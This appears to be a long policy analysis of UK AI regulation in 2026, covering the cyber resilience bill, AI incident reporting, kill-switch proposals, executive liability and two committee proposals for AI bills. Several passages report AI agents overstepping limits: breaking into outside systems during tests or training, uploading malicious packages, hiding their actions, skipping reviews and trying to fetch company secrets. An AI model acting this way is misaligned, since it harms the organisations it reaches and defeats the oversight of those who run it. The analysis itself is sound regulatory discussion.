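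The news prompted Anthropic to check its own agents. In a report published in July and expanded in September, it revealed that several of its models had reached other organisations' live systems during security tests. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the test environments connected to the internet. According to IT Pro, four versions of Claude were involved.

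In another case, outside researchers attributed more than 2,000 malicious packages, uploaded in May to the public code library RubyGems, to a group of OpenAI agents. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website during training, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Narayan told an audience in London that the Australian government had said it knew of no access to personal medical records and had no evidence of wider damage (Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*).

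These incidents raise a problem for the government's view that the law should regulate AI at the point of use. OpenAI and Anthropic were running the agents themselves, so there was no deployer for a sector regulator to supervise. Narayan urged developers not to release a system whose risks they could not control, but in these cases the harm occurred before release.

In the TechRadar article, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that no model "went rogue" and that the companies had failed to configure and monitor their systems properly. That is a fair description of Anthropic's cases but is less convincing for Hugging Face, where, according to the Commons Library, the agents also took steps to hide what they had done.

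Criminal law also fits poorly. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence only if the offender knows that the access is unauthorised. A developer whose agent breaks in unexpectedly lacks that knowledge, and nobody can prosecute the agent. A clause proposed at the bill's Commons report stage in June would have made ministers review whether to amend the 1990 Act, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The clause concerned cyber resilience in general and was proposed a month before OpenAI's disclosure.

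### What the bill requires of a hospital or a power company

The bill, introduced in November 2025, amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which set minimum security standards for organisations that the country depends on. The regulations cover operators of essential services in health, energy, drinking water, transport and digital infrastructure, as well as online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing companies.

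The bill would extend regulation to medium and large companies that manage other organisations' IT. It would also cover data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten if they serve only their owner, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026). The bill would include "large load controllers" too, which are organisations that can remotely control at least 300 megawatts of demand from consumer appliances, such as car chargers and heat pumps.

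The boiler retailer from the earlier example would not be covered. Suppose, though, that a much larger heating company lets an AI agent decide when its customers' heat pumps run. If each pump draws three kilowatts, the company would cross the threshold at about 100,000 homes, and the energy department and Ofgem would jointly regulate its security. At that scale, an agent that switched on all the pumps at once could endanger the local electricity supply.

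A regulated company that suffers a serious incident would have to notify the authorities within 24 hours, send a full report within 72 hours and tell affected customers. It could be fined up to £17 million or 4% of global turnover for breaking the rules, according to Felix in *Building a resilient nation*.

The bill's rules for critical suppliers matter most to AI developers. In 2024 an attack on Synnovis, which runs pathology services for the NHS, led to about 11,000 cancelled appointments and cost the public an estimated £32.7 million, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Under the bill, a regulator could designate a company like Synnovis as a critical supplier and regulate it directly. The regulator would have to find that an incident could interrupt the company's supplies, and that the interruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or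 daily life in all or part of the UK. Regulations would set the supplier's duties later.

In August the government proposed further powers over the companies that buy technology. Ministers could direct an operator to add security measures, phase out a supplier's products or, in the most serious cases, stop buying them, according to IT Pro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures*. The proposal was aimed at suppliers connected to hostile states, so the most likely AI target would be a Chinese model. Unlike a fine on a foreign developer, a direction can work without the developer's cooperation, because the operator has to obey it.

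Many large businesses remain outside the scheme, including retailers and carmakers. Cyber attacks halted online sales at Marks & Spencer and production at Jaguar Land Rover for weeks (Miller, *Cyber security*), but the scheme covers neither industry. Lord Birt complained that the bill covered only 12 sectors. He proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which could recommend adding sectors as threats changed. Ministers rejected a single regulator.

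### From an "AI-shaped hole" to a government clause

In February, when the bill was in committee in the Commons, Ben Spencer, then a Conservative shadow minister, moved an amendment on how companies report incidents (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). It would have made them consider whether an incident involved a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system, even if someone had prevented the damage. The amendment came five months before the Hugging Face disclosure and was close to a rule on AI near misses, but it did not lead to one.

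The Lords gave the bill its second reading on 14 July. The minister told peers that the government regulated "only where we must" and that the rules were a precise instrument for protecting essential services (Westminster Brief). Several peers were unimpressed, and Howse (2026) reported in *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* that the bill was described as having an "AI-shaped hole in it".

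Lord Tarassenko then tabled three amendments to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers, citing the recent incidents. Ministers declined to bring AI developers into the bill's scope when the committee met in early September. By then the bill had a new sponsor, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which had proposed 64 amendments, mainly on matters such as high-risk suppliers.

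The Australian case became public later that month, and on 12 October, at Imperial College London, Narayan announced a change of approach. In a written statement the same day, he said the government was considering how the bill could protect against "loss of control" and how companies might share lessons from AI incidents. He also said officials were planning how to respond if agents caused serious harm. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he told his audience that the changes would include reporting serious incidents and near misses.

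Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told IT Pro that this contained no timetable, no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers. She warned that even incident reporting might apply only to the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services.

A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled its amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment was meant to help the authorities understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Details would follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry. The same package limited information sharing abroad to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. British officials could therefore share what they learned about an American developer's agent with the United States, a Five Eyes member,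 but not with most members of the G20, where the Prime Minister hopes to agree common rules.

The Lords added the clause to the bill at report stage, and MPs debated it in late November. The government's case for urgency had strengthened by then. More AI-assisted attacks reached the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The bill had not become law by the beginning of December, when that article called it "upcoming".

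One of the November attacks hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and some of its services were still offline a week later. The Prime Minister called the attack "AI-enabled". The bill does not regulate government departments as essential services, so a similar attack would not in itself trigger the 24-hour duty. Ministers are protecting departments' systems by other means. Two pilots had already used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments, and Narayan extended the programme in October.

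### Sweeping or narrow?

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) presented the government's clause as a major extension of state power. On her account, ministers would get broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their models. They could impose sanctions on companies that refused.

Miller thought the clause addressed very little of the problem. He described it as a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller works for HelmGuard, a firm with a commercial interest in AI security, but his description matches the purpose the government gave when it tabled the amendment.

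The two accounts are compatible, since Smith lists what ministers might eventually demand and Miller explains what has to go wrong before they can. If an agent disrupts a hospital, the hospital can hand over its own records, but perhaps only the developer knows how the model behaved in testing or can rerun it under the same conditions. A useful investigation might therefore require information, access or new tests from a company in California. Without an incident, though, the clause as Miller describes it would not give officials a routine right to examine a model before its release, so it would not replace the compulsory testing that Labour planned in 2024.

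Remarks by Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, support the narrower reading. In early December he was asked whether the law should force developers to allow independent testing, as the head of MI6 had suggested they must. He replied that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it passed such a law, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. This would be strange if the government had taken a general power to inspect and test those same companies a few weeks earlier. He may have seen a difference between investigating a failure in a British hospital and demanding a model before release, since a developer would find it much harder to justify refusing the first.

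Smith argued that the critical supplier rules could bring a model and its developer within the bill, even if the developer was foreign, when an energy company or a data centre used the model. This is plausible for a model that an electricity network uses through an API, because the network's operations might stop if the developer's servers failed. The regulator would still have to show that such a failure would seriously affect the economy or daily life, and a chatbot that answered billing questions would not meet that test.

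Smith's argument is weaker for open-weight models. Once the network has downloaded a copy, an incident at the developer's offices does not stop the copy working. The ordinary test concerns interrupted supplies, so it would be hard to apply to a developer that put a model online and has supplied nothing since. If the copy behaved dangerously and caused an incident, a regulator could pursue the network, but the developer would be in scope only if the new clause or its regulations went beyond the ordinary test.

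The sanctions a foreign developer would face are also uncertain. If the ordinary maximum applied, a company with a turnover of £20 billion could be fined £800 million, but the fine could be hard to collect, as Ofcom has found with overseas websites. Ministers would have more leverage if they could stop British hospitals and power companies from buying the developer's products. However, they proposed that power for suppliers that threaten national security, and using it would also hurt the customers.

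Smith also warned that regulation delays new technology. She cited research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Those figures predate the clause, so they don't measure its effect, but they do show that Britain already loses some access without a frontier AI law. In June, MPs had voted 255 to 77 against a different response to this dependence, a proposal to make the government publish a strategy on digital sovereignty, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

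The most important decisions about developers will come in regulations. As drafted, the bill would let ministers bring new kinds of organisation into the scheme without another Act, and the duties of critical suppliers also depend on regulations. The House of Lords committee that examines such powers reported on the bill in July. In response, Lord Clement-Jones tried to remove a power that would let a minister change what official reports on the cyber rules must cover (amendment paper, UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). When the bill becomes law, developers will probably have no new duty until ministers have consulted and written the rules, and ministers have been slow to use their similar power over chatbots.

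Smith feared that peers and MPs would have almost no chance to examine a clause introduced so late. MPs debated it a month later but settled little. When Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

### Near misses

As Miller noticed, the phrase "loss of oversight or control" leaves a gap because a company cannot lose oversight it never had. Suppose the heating company connects an agent to its customers' heat pumps and assigns nobody to watch it. If the agent then cuts the heating across a town, a lawyer could argue that the company had not lost oversight because it never had any. A court might well reject this argument, since accepting it would reward the most careless companies, and "control" might cover the case anyway. Ministers could still remove the doubt by referring to an absence of oversight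 as well as a loss of it.

A near miss is harder to fit under the clause, which depends on an incident. HelmGuard began monitoring its own agents and found them changing colleagues' code, skipping compulsory reviews and installing unapproved outside software. One tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, where a person checking only the final result would have missed them. Under the bill, Miller wrote, a company would report something like this voluntarily, if at all.

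The table shows how the bill would apply to five events if the clause has the trigger Miller describes and no regulator has designated the developer as a critical supplier.

| Event | Who must report it? | Could ministers use the AI clause? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent cuts the heating for a whole town | The heating company, if it is a large load controller | Yes, if the company lost oversight or control |
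| A safety limit stops the agent before it cuts the heating | Probably nobody | Probably not |
| A developer's test agent escapes and disrupts a British hospital | The hospital | Yes, though the evidence may be abroad |
| A developer's test agent escapes and harms nobody | Nobody | Probably not |
| A boiler retailer's assistant gives dangerous advice | Nobody | No |

The third row is the outcome Polo predicted, where the victim has the duty to report although the developer has most of the information. The fourth row is the sort of case Narayan said he wanted to learn from.

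Parliament has closed a similar gap for self-driving vehicles, where inspectors will be able to investigate near misses. This is easier for vehicles than for AI agents, because each authorised vehicle has a company responsible for it and officials know which vehicles to watch. A duty to report every mistake an agent makes would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, so a workable rule would need a threshold. It might cover cases where an agent got outside the limits its operator had set and reached, or tried to reach, another organisation's systems. The Hugging Face and Anthropic cases and the attempt at HelmGuard suggest different boundaries for that definition, since the HelmGuard agent was after its own company's secrets rather than another organisation's.

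Reporting also depends on somebody noticing the incident. Neal Swaelens, the chief executive of Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that incidents involving agents keep coming to light months afterwards, as in Australia. He wanted any reporting duty to come with a requirement to monitor what agents do while they are running. Without that requirement, companies that monitored their agents less would find fewer incidents to report.

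### The kill switch

Some parliamentarians wanted a power to stop a dangerous system as well as to investigate it. Alex Sobel, whose separate bill would ban superintelligence, proposed one for the Commons report stage in June. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would have allowed regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems "used or deployed by a data centre".

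The trigger was "an AI security or operational emergency", which Computer Weekly described as a catastrophic risk to people's lives, essential services or national security. Control AI, which campaigns for stricter regulation, backed the proposal. If Parliament had approved the clause, ministers would still have had to make regulations to create the switch, and could have chosen not to.

The wording would have caused problems because a data centre usually rents space or computing power to other companies, and those companies use the AI. A developer whose model ran on rented servers could have argued that the data centre neither used nor deployed it. The minister might then have been able only to close the whole data centre, shutting down every other customer's systems too. Sobel's definition of AI was also wide enough to include a spam filter. It covered any machine-based system that can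 infer from its input how to produce predictions, digital content or recommendations, so the trigger would have been almost the only limit on the power.

The clause did not get into the bill. In the Lords, Clement-Jones tried again with an amendment that also covered dangerous AI systems and data centres. He called it a "vital safety net" to stop a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure, according to IT Pro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Some in the industry agreed, including Richard Wainwright of the identity management company Okta, who told Infosecurity Magazine that the bill should consider kill switches because safety had to be built into the infrastructure.

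The government refused, saying that Britain could not simply turn AI off and that blocking a model at home would not stop people building or misusing it elsewhere. The second point is true, but it doesn't address what Sobel and Clement-Jones proposed, which was to stop a system that was endangering British infrastructure. Part of that system might be running in a British data centre, where a minister could enforce a shutdown. The government's reasoning is much stronger if the agent runs on servers in Texas, because a British shutdown order would then do nothing and the affected hospital would have to disconnect itself.

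An order could also do great damage. Turning off a data centre to stop one agent might cut off a hospital's records or a bank's payments. The TechRadar author argued that organisations would do better to know which passwords and networks each agent can reach, so that they can cut off that agent alone. He added that no emergency power would have prevented the Anthropic incidents or the RubyGems uploads, although a last-resort power is meant for use after prevention has failed.

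A data centre company could ask the High Court to review a shutdown order, as with other ministerial decisions. The court would consider whether the emergency met the legal test, though judges are usually cautious about overruling ministers on national security. Even an urgent hearing might come after the servers had been shut down. If the company won, neither it nor customers who had lost business could normally claim damages just because the order was unlawful. A bill creating this power would therefore need its own compensation rules, especially if a minister could act on incomplete evidence.

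Ministers may already have some of the powers the campaigners want. Felix noted that the bill lets the Secretary of State give binding directions for national security and will regulate data centres above the size threshold. A direction to isolate a particular machine might be lawful under that power if the threat were serious enough. It would help to settle this before an emergency, because a minister unsure of the law may hesitate, and a data centre's lawyers would certainly question whether the direction was lawful.

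### Should executives be personally liable?

Peers also debated whether executives should be personally liable under the bill (SC Media UK, *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*). Felix had written that directors would become legally responsible for overseeing cyber risk. That may describe what a regulator will expect of a well-run company, but the fines he listed apply to organisations, and directors do not have to pay them.

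The case for personal liability is strongest where fines work badly. A fine on an NHS trust takes money from patient care and does not affect the executive who ignored the warnings. In a large private company, the shareholders pay, perhaps years after the person responsible has left. The EU's equivalent law, the NIS2 Directive, requires senior management to approve the organisation's cyber security measures and allows them to be held liable for failures. For some essential organisations, the authorities can also seek a temporary ban on the chief executive.

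One difficulty is defining what the executive would be liable for. Few directors can judge whether an AI agent is secure, and a rule that punished them for every breach would punish some whose organisations had been careful. Personal liability could also discourage honest reporting. An engineer who has 24 hours to tell a regulator about a serious incident may hesitate if the report could end an executive's career or be used to prosecute that executive.

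The Automated Vehicles Act offers a way round this. Under its information offences, senior managers can go to prison for being party to hiding or falsifying safety information, but not for a crash alone. A similar offence in the cyber bill would punish executives who concealed an agent's break-in, but not those who reported it promptly. It would be particularly suitable for AI developers, because investigators depend on them for evidence that nobody else has. But it would apply only once regulations required developers to provide that evidence, and British prosecutors would struggle to reach an executive living in San Francisco.

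### Who pays for an agent's break-in

The bill would not provide for compensation. Suppose a developer's test agent escapes and shuts down a hospital's blood-testing service, with effects like those of the Synnovis attack. The hospital would have to report the incident, and a regulator could fine the hospital if its defences were poor. A patient who became seriously ill because of a delayed test would have to sue in negligence for compensation.

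Her claim against the developer might be easier than the boiler customer's. If the agent escaped because someone left a test environment connected to the internet, her lawyers could point to an ordinary human mistake and would not have to explain the model's behaviour. The developer was running the agent itself, so it would have no retailer to blame. It would also struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape after OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced one. Later claimants can therefore use public incident reports to show what a careful developer ought to have known, even if the law requiring disclosure gives them no right to sue.

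She would still have to persuade a court that the developer owed a duty of care to a stranger in a hospital, a question no English court has decided. Much of the hospital's own loss would be the cost of rearranging thousands of appointments, which is pure economic loss if the agent damaged none of its property. Like the café next to the boiler explosion, the hospital would probably have to bear that cost itself.

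## The human rights committee's proposal for a cross-sector AI bill

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of six MPs and six peers from several parties, wants a law for AI in every sector, covering everything from the training of a model to its use in decisions about people. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, by contrast, would protect a hospital's computers but do nothing for a nurse unfairly rejected by the hospital's recruitment software. The committee published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, after receiving more than 70 written submissions and holding ten evidence sessions. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, the committee made 20 recommendations but drafted no clauses.

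### Why the committee thinks the law burdens the wrong companies

Suppose a hotel group recruits reception staff with an online tool that a software vendor built on a developer's foundation model and sells to several hundred employers. The tool reads each application, scores a recorded interview and recommends a shortlist. It tends to give low scores to people returning from a career break, most of whom are women. One of these women receives a rejection email and does not know that software scored her.

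If she finds out, she can claim against the hotel group under the Equality Act 2010 for indirect discrimination, meaning a practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage and that the employer cannot justify. The vendor is not her prospective employer, so she would probably have to show that it knowingly helped the hotel group to discriminate. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the committee concluded that the Act may not reach developers because it does not extend to dealings between businesses. The Human Rights Act 1998 binds only public authorities, so it would apply to an NHS trust that used the tool but not to the private companies that made it.

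The committee found that, across UK law, most of the relevant duties begin when somebody puts a system to use, and they fall on the deployer. The committee thinks responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

In the recruitment case, the hotel group is probably not the party best placed to detect bias. Suppose 60 people apply for a job, the tool shortlists one in five, and none of the six applicants returning from a career break gets through. The hotel group could not conclude much from this, because a fair tool would produce the same result about a quarter of the time. The vendor may have data on thousands of such applicants across its customers, so it could see the pattern. The developer could test whether the underlying model counts a career break against applicants. Yet equality law puts the main duty on the hotel group, which has the weakest evidence.

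### Risk classes, bans and approval

The committee's bill would sort AI systems and models by risk and impose heavier duties on the riskier ones. The committee's examples of low-risk uses are planning social events, shopping and simple administration. The Act would set out broad principles and leave the detail to codes of practice, which are quicker to update.

The boiler retailer's assistant shows how hard it could be to classify AI systems by risk. It books engineers and answers questions about bills, so it looks like a low-risk administrative tool until a customer asks about gas. A foundation model is harder to classify, since the same model might be used to plan a party and to screen job applicants. Classifying models by their riskiest possible use would make nearly every general-purpose model high-risk, while classifying them by the developer's intended use would give developers a reason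 to understate what they intend.

The committee proposes making some uses of AI illegal. It names subliminal techniques, emotional inference and the inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data, and wants a public consultation to settle the precise list. If the recruitment tool claimed to measure an applicant's enthusiasm from her face and voice, the vendor would probably have to remove that feature. The ban would also affect the state, which already uses AI for predictive policing and to identify people in public by their biometric data. Whether those uses remained legal would depend on what the bill counted as "inappropriate".

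The committee would also prohibit the development and supply of very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control. Its two examples are artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most tasks, and artificial superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The committee's press release, reprinted by Wired-GOV as *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, does not mention this proposal, although it is much bigger than a ban on emotion scoring.

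Testers can only look for a capacity to evade control once a developer has trained the model, by which time the developer would already have broken a ban on development. Parliament would therefore need an earlier trigger, such as the computing power a company plans to use or the results from a smaller version of the model. It would also have to decide how much risk is too much. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face evaded control but did not cause widespread harm, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the ban would cover the model behind them.

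Outside the banned uses, any system with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before a company could supply or deploy it. A new oversight body could test the system, refuse permission, and order a company to withdraw a product already on the market, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. This goes further than Labour's planned frontier bill, which would have let developers decide whether to release their models. The committee also wants to give AISI a statutory basis and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones for testing.

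### What each company would have to do

Everyone in the supply chain of a high-risk system would have a duty of due diligence. They would have to find out whether the system creates an unacceptable risk to human rights and take the steps needed to prevent it. What this required would depend on each company's role and the seriousness of the risk. The committee thinks the EU's AI Act, which also sorts uses of AI by risk, "may provide a useful point of departure" for defining the duty.

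Companies would also have to pass enough information down the chain for deployers to do their own checks. If the developer found that its model marked people down for career breaks, it would have to tell the vendor, and the vendor would have to tell the hotel group or fix the problem. The developer would not have to give the vendor its source code or every training document.

The applicant would learn that the hotel group used AI and get an understandable explanation of what it was used for. When software makes a significant decision about her without meaningful human involvement, data protection law already lets her make her case, ask for a person to intervene and contest the decision. The hotel group might try to avoid these duties by having a manager approve the tool's rejections, perhaps 300 of them in an hour. The committee wants regulations to make clear that the mere presence of a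 person does not count as meaningful involvement.

The table applies the recommendations to the recruitment tool, on the assumption that the bill would treat it as high-risk.

| Party | Main duties today | What the committee's bill would probably add |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Data protection law, where it uses personal data | Check the model for serious risks to rights; tell the vendor about its data and known faults; submit the model to AISI if it is powerful enough |
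| Vendor | Data protection law | Get approval before selling the tool; test its scores for discrimination; remove emotion scoring; pass its findings to the hotel group |
| Hotel group | Equality and data protection law | Check that the tool suits its own jobs and applicants; tell applicants about it; make sure a person can really change the result |
| Oversight body | Does not exist | Test and approve the tool; investigate complaints; impose penalties; order withdrawal or a remedy |

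The bill would have to specify whether one approval of a product covered every employer that used it. Requiring several hundred employers to seek permission for an identical product would be wasteful. But if a hotel group changed the scoring, or used a tool approved for choosing receptionists to choose managers, the oversight body would never have examined that version or use.

### Remedies and who pays

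The applicant can take the hotel group to an employment tribunal without paying a fee, and the losing side does not usually pay the winner's costs. But under the Equality Act, the employer has to disprove discrimination only after the claimant has shown facts from which the tribunal could infer it. She may not have those facts, because she cannot see how the tool scored other people. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) asked for a reversed burden of proof to help victims of algorithmic discrimination. If the burden were reversed from the start of a case, the hotel group would have to produce the scores or lose the case.

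The committee recommended a cheaper route to redress, in which its proposed oversight body would take complaints and order remedies in individual cases without prohibitive costs for the person affected. The Financial Ombudsman Service already does something similar for bank customers, who pay nothing and can make an award binding on the bank by accepting it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can fine companies but cannot award compensation.

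This would make it easier for the applicant to get paid, but it might not change who pays. The committee's press release includes neither strict liability nor a ban on the contract terms that let developers pass liability on, although the committee strongly criticised those terms. Suppose the applicant's loss is £15,000 and the hotel group's contract caps the vendor's liability at £4,000. If the oversight body could make an order only against the hotel group, as the company that rejected her, the group would pay £15,000 and recover at most £4,000. If the body could also make orders against the vendor and the developer, the cap would not protect either of them from her claim. As with the vehicle-style scheme, Parliament would also have to control terms that made the hotel group indemnify them.

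The due diligence duty could affect liability indirectly, because a developer that ignored it would find it harder to convince a court that it had taken reasonable care. The boiler customer would still have to establish that the developer owed her a duty of care.

Having the oversight body handle both approval and redress is also awkward. If it had passed the recruitment tool as safe, it would then have to decide whether that tool had treated the applicant unlawfully. A separate panel could hear complaints. The bill should also say that approval does not by itself defeat a claim. Otherwise, a vendor could defend itself by citing a test that missed the problem.

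### Lord Holmes's AI Authority

The committee's bill is much more demanding than the best-known earlier proposal, Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. Lord Holmes introduced it in November 2023. It passed the Lords but fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, and he reintroduced it in March 2025. Neither version became law.

According to *AI Regulation Report 2* (Holmes, 2025), Holmes's bill would set up an AI Authority to monitor how well the whole regulatory framework works. The Authority would look for gaps between existing regulators and encourage them to take a consistent approach, but it would not replace them. Ministers would have to make regulations requiring any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to appoint a responsible officer to ensure that the business uses AI safely, ethically and without bias. Independent auditors accredited by the Authority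 could examine the business's systems. In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, Holmes also stressed the bill's rules on labelling and on the use of copyrighted works.

In the recruitment case, the hotel group, the vendor and the developer would each need an officer. The applicant would then have someone to complain to, and a company would find it harder to claim that nobody was responsible for the tool. But each officer would work for their own company, and the vendor could sell the tool without asking anyone's permission. Even a shop that used AI only to write adverts would need an officer, though it would have few or no duties under the committee's risk classes.

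In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, Holmes again argued that the government should end its "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach" and pass a cross-sector bill based on principles and outcomes (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A peer on the government's side asked ministers when they would consult, whether they would regulate AI at the point of development, and whether they accepted the case for an oversight body. The peer said the government was legislating across sectors on cyber security but hesitating to do the same on AI safety (Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill*).

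The minister agreed with peers that there was no trade-off between regulation and growth, but gave the Regulating for Growth Bill as the example (Parallel Parliament). The bill's sandboxes could help a vendor test a recruitment tool under supervision, but they would not give job applicants a right to know about the tool once it was on general sale.

### The burden on business

The App Association, a trade body for small software developers, asked the committee to consider their perspective. In its submission, *ACT Comment re Joint Committee on Human Rights Inquiry* (2025), it pointed out that simpler forms of AI already help many disabled people in Britain. The committee accepted that the law should not place unjustified burdens on companies, particularly small ones, and its risk classes are meant to prevent such burdens.

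Risk classes do not solve the problem for a small company with a high-risk product. If the recruitment vendor has ten staff, it may struggle to pay for testing and approval. Exempting it because of its size would be a mistake, since its tool might screen 40,000 applicants a year. The duty on developers to share information would save it some of the work. The oversight body could also publish a standard test for recruitment tools. Using it would cost a small vendor less than designing its own.

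Approval is also difficult because AI products keep changing after release. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, gave this as a reason the technology sector fears that heavy regulation would stifle innovation. If the developer replaces its model every few months, the tool the vendor sells in July may behave quite differently from the one the oversight body approved in January. Requiring a new application for every update would delay security fixes as well as new features. The US medical device regulator can approve a plan for expected changes along with the device, so the manufacturer need not apply again for each one. A British bill could allow the same and require a new application only for changes outside the plan.

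Meta and Microsoft gave evidence to the committee in February, and technology companies told it that they would welcome more consistent standards between countries, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. For a company that already complies with the EU's rules, a British approval process with different tests could cost more than a strict process that used the EU's tests.

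### One regulator or many

Ludlam and her co-authors, of the law firm Brabners, also doubted that one body could understand how every industry uses AI. They compared healthcare with legal services and warned against a one-size-fits-all approach. The regulators who gave evidence in February preferred a coordinating body to a single super-regulator, Computer Weekly reported.

Expertise matters most when a regulator judges a particular use of AI. A medicines regulator knows which errors in a diagnostic tool would endanger patients, and a general AI body would need years to learn this. But no existing regulator covers the whole recruitment case. The ICO is responsible for the applicant's data, the Equality and Human Rights Commission for discrimination, and the employment tribunal for her compensation. Witnesses told the committee that people do not know where to complain.

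The committee's list of functions suggests a reasonable way to divide the work. The new body could receive complaints, keep a public record of incidents, and approve high-risk systems that no regulator now checks before release. The medicines regulator could continue to approve medical devices that contain AI. The bill would have to name the lead regulator for each use, or a hospital might need two approvals for the same scanner.

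Developers could face a similar problem, because the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has proposed a separate regulator for frontier safety. If Parliament adopted both committees' plans unchanged, a developer might have to deal with AISI, the safety regulator and the human rights committee's oversight body about the same model.

### Can present law cope?

The ICO told the committee that the challenges AI poses to privacy and data protection were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". The results of its audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools, published in November 2024, support this. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with particular protected characteristics, and others guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, which the companies accepted in full or in part. So the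 committee's claim that the law targets deployers is too simple for data protection law, which can also apply to vendors and sometimes developers.

The ICO's answer, however, covered only its own field. Data protection law cannot be used to check whether an assistant gives the boiler customer safe advice about gas. Even for recruitment tools, the companies had agreed to the audits, and the ICO could not have blocked a tool before launch. The ICO's evidence is a good reason to increase its funding and use its powers fully, but it does not address the committee's points about equality law, testing before release or compensation.

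### The government's response

The government's reply was due by 14 November. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments and that the campaign group joined others in writing to the Prime Minister. The reply came six days late. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the government did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory basis for AISI, and said it would keep the existing framework under review.

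In March, before the committee reported, Baroness Lloyd explained ministers' position to a peer, saying that the UK already complied with its human rights obligations, including through the Human Rights Act (Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026)). That does not help the hotel applicant, because a private company rejected her. Sobel, the committee's chair, said that taking a wait-and-see approach in such a fast-moving sector meant recognising growing risks too late, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*.

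The committee also wants the bill to give full effect to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. The UK has signed but not ratified the treaty, which is not yet in force. The Prime Minister wants countries to agree common principles before Britain legislates, and the treaty already contains some on human rights. But each government can choose whether to apply those principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", so ratification alone might not put new duties on the vendor or the developer.

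One of the committee's recommendations does not need an AI bill. Data protection law already lets ministers make regulations defining meaningful human involvement, and they could use this power to stop the hotel group relying on a manager who never reads the applications.

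## The business committee's proposal for an AI Safety and Security Bill

The human rights committee wants rules for every kind of AI, including recruitment tools. On 18 November 2026, nine weeks after it reported, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a plan for an AI Safety and Security Bill that concentrates on the companies training the most capable models. The committee, made up of 11 MPs and chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, makes an economic case for the bill. Based on its reading of OECD estimates, it says AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but that the country will not get the full benefit unless people trust the technology.

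Much of the evidence came from a hearing on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns, and MPs then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The companies disagreed about whether the law should bind them. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said that safety rules should be mandatory, and Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said that some should be, starting with incident reporting. Google DeepMind's representative said only that his company's priority was standards, and Meta's pointed out that Britain already had sector regulators, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

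### Who would decide what

Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new, separate regulator would enforce the rules. According to SCL, the regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service already in use. AISI would therefore keep roughly its current role, which its director told MPs does not include certifying models.

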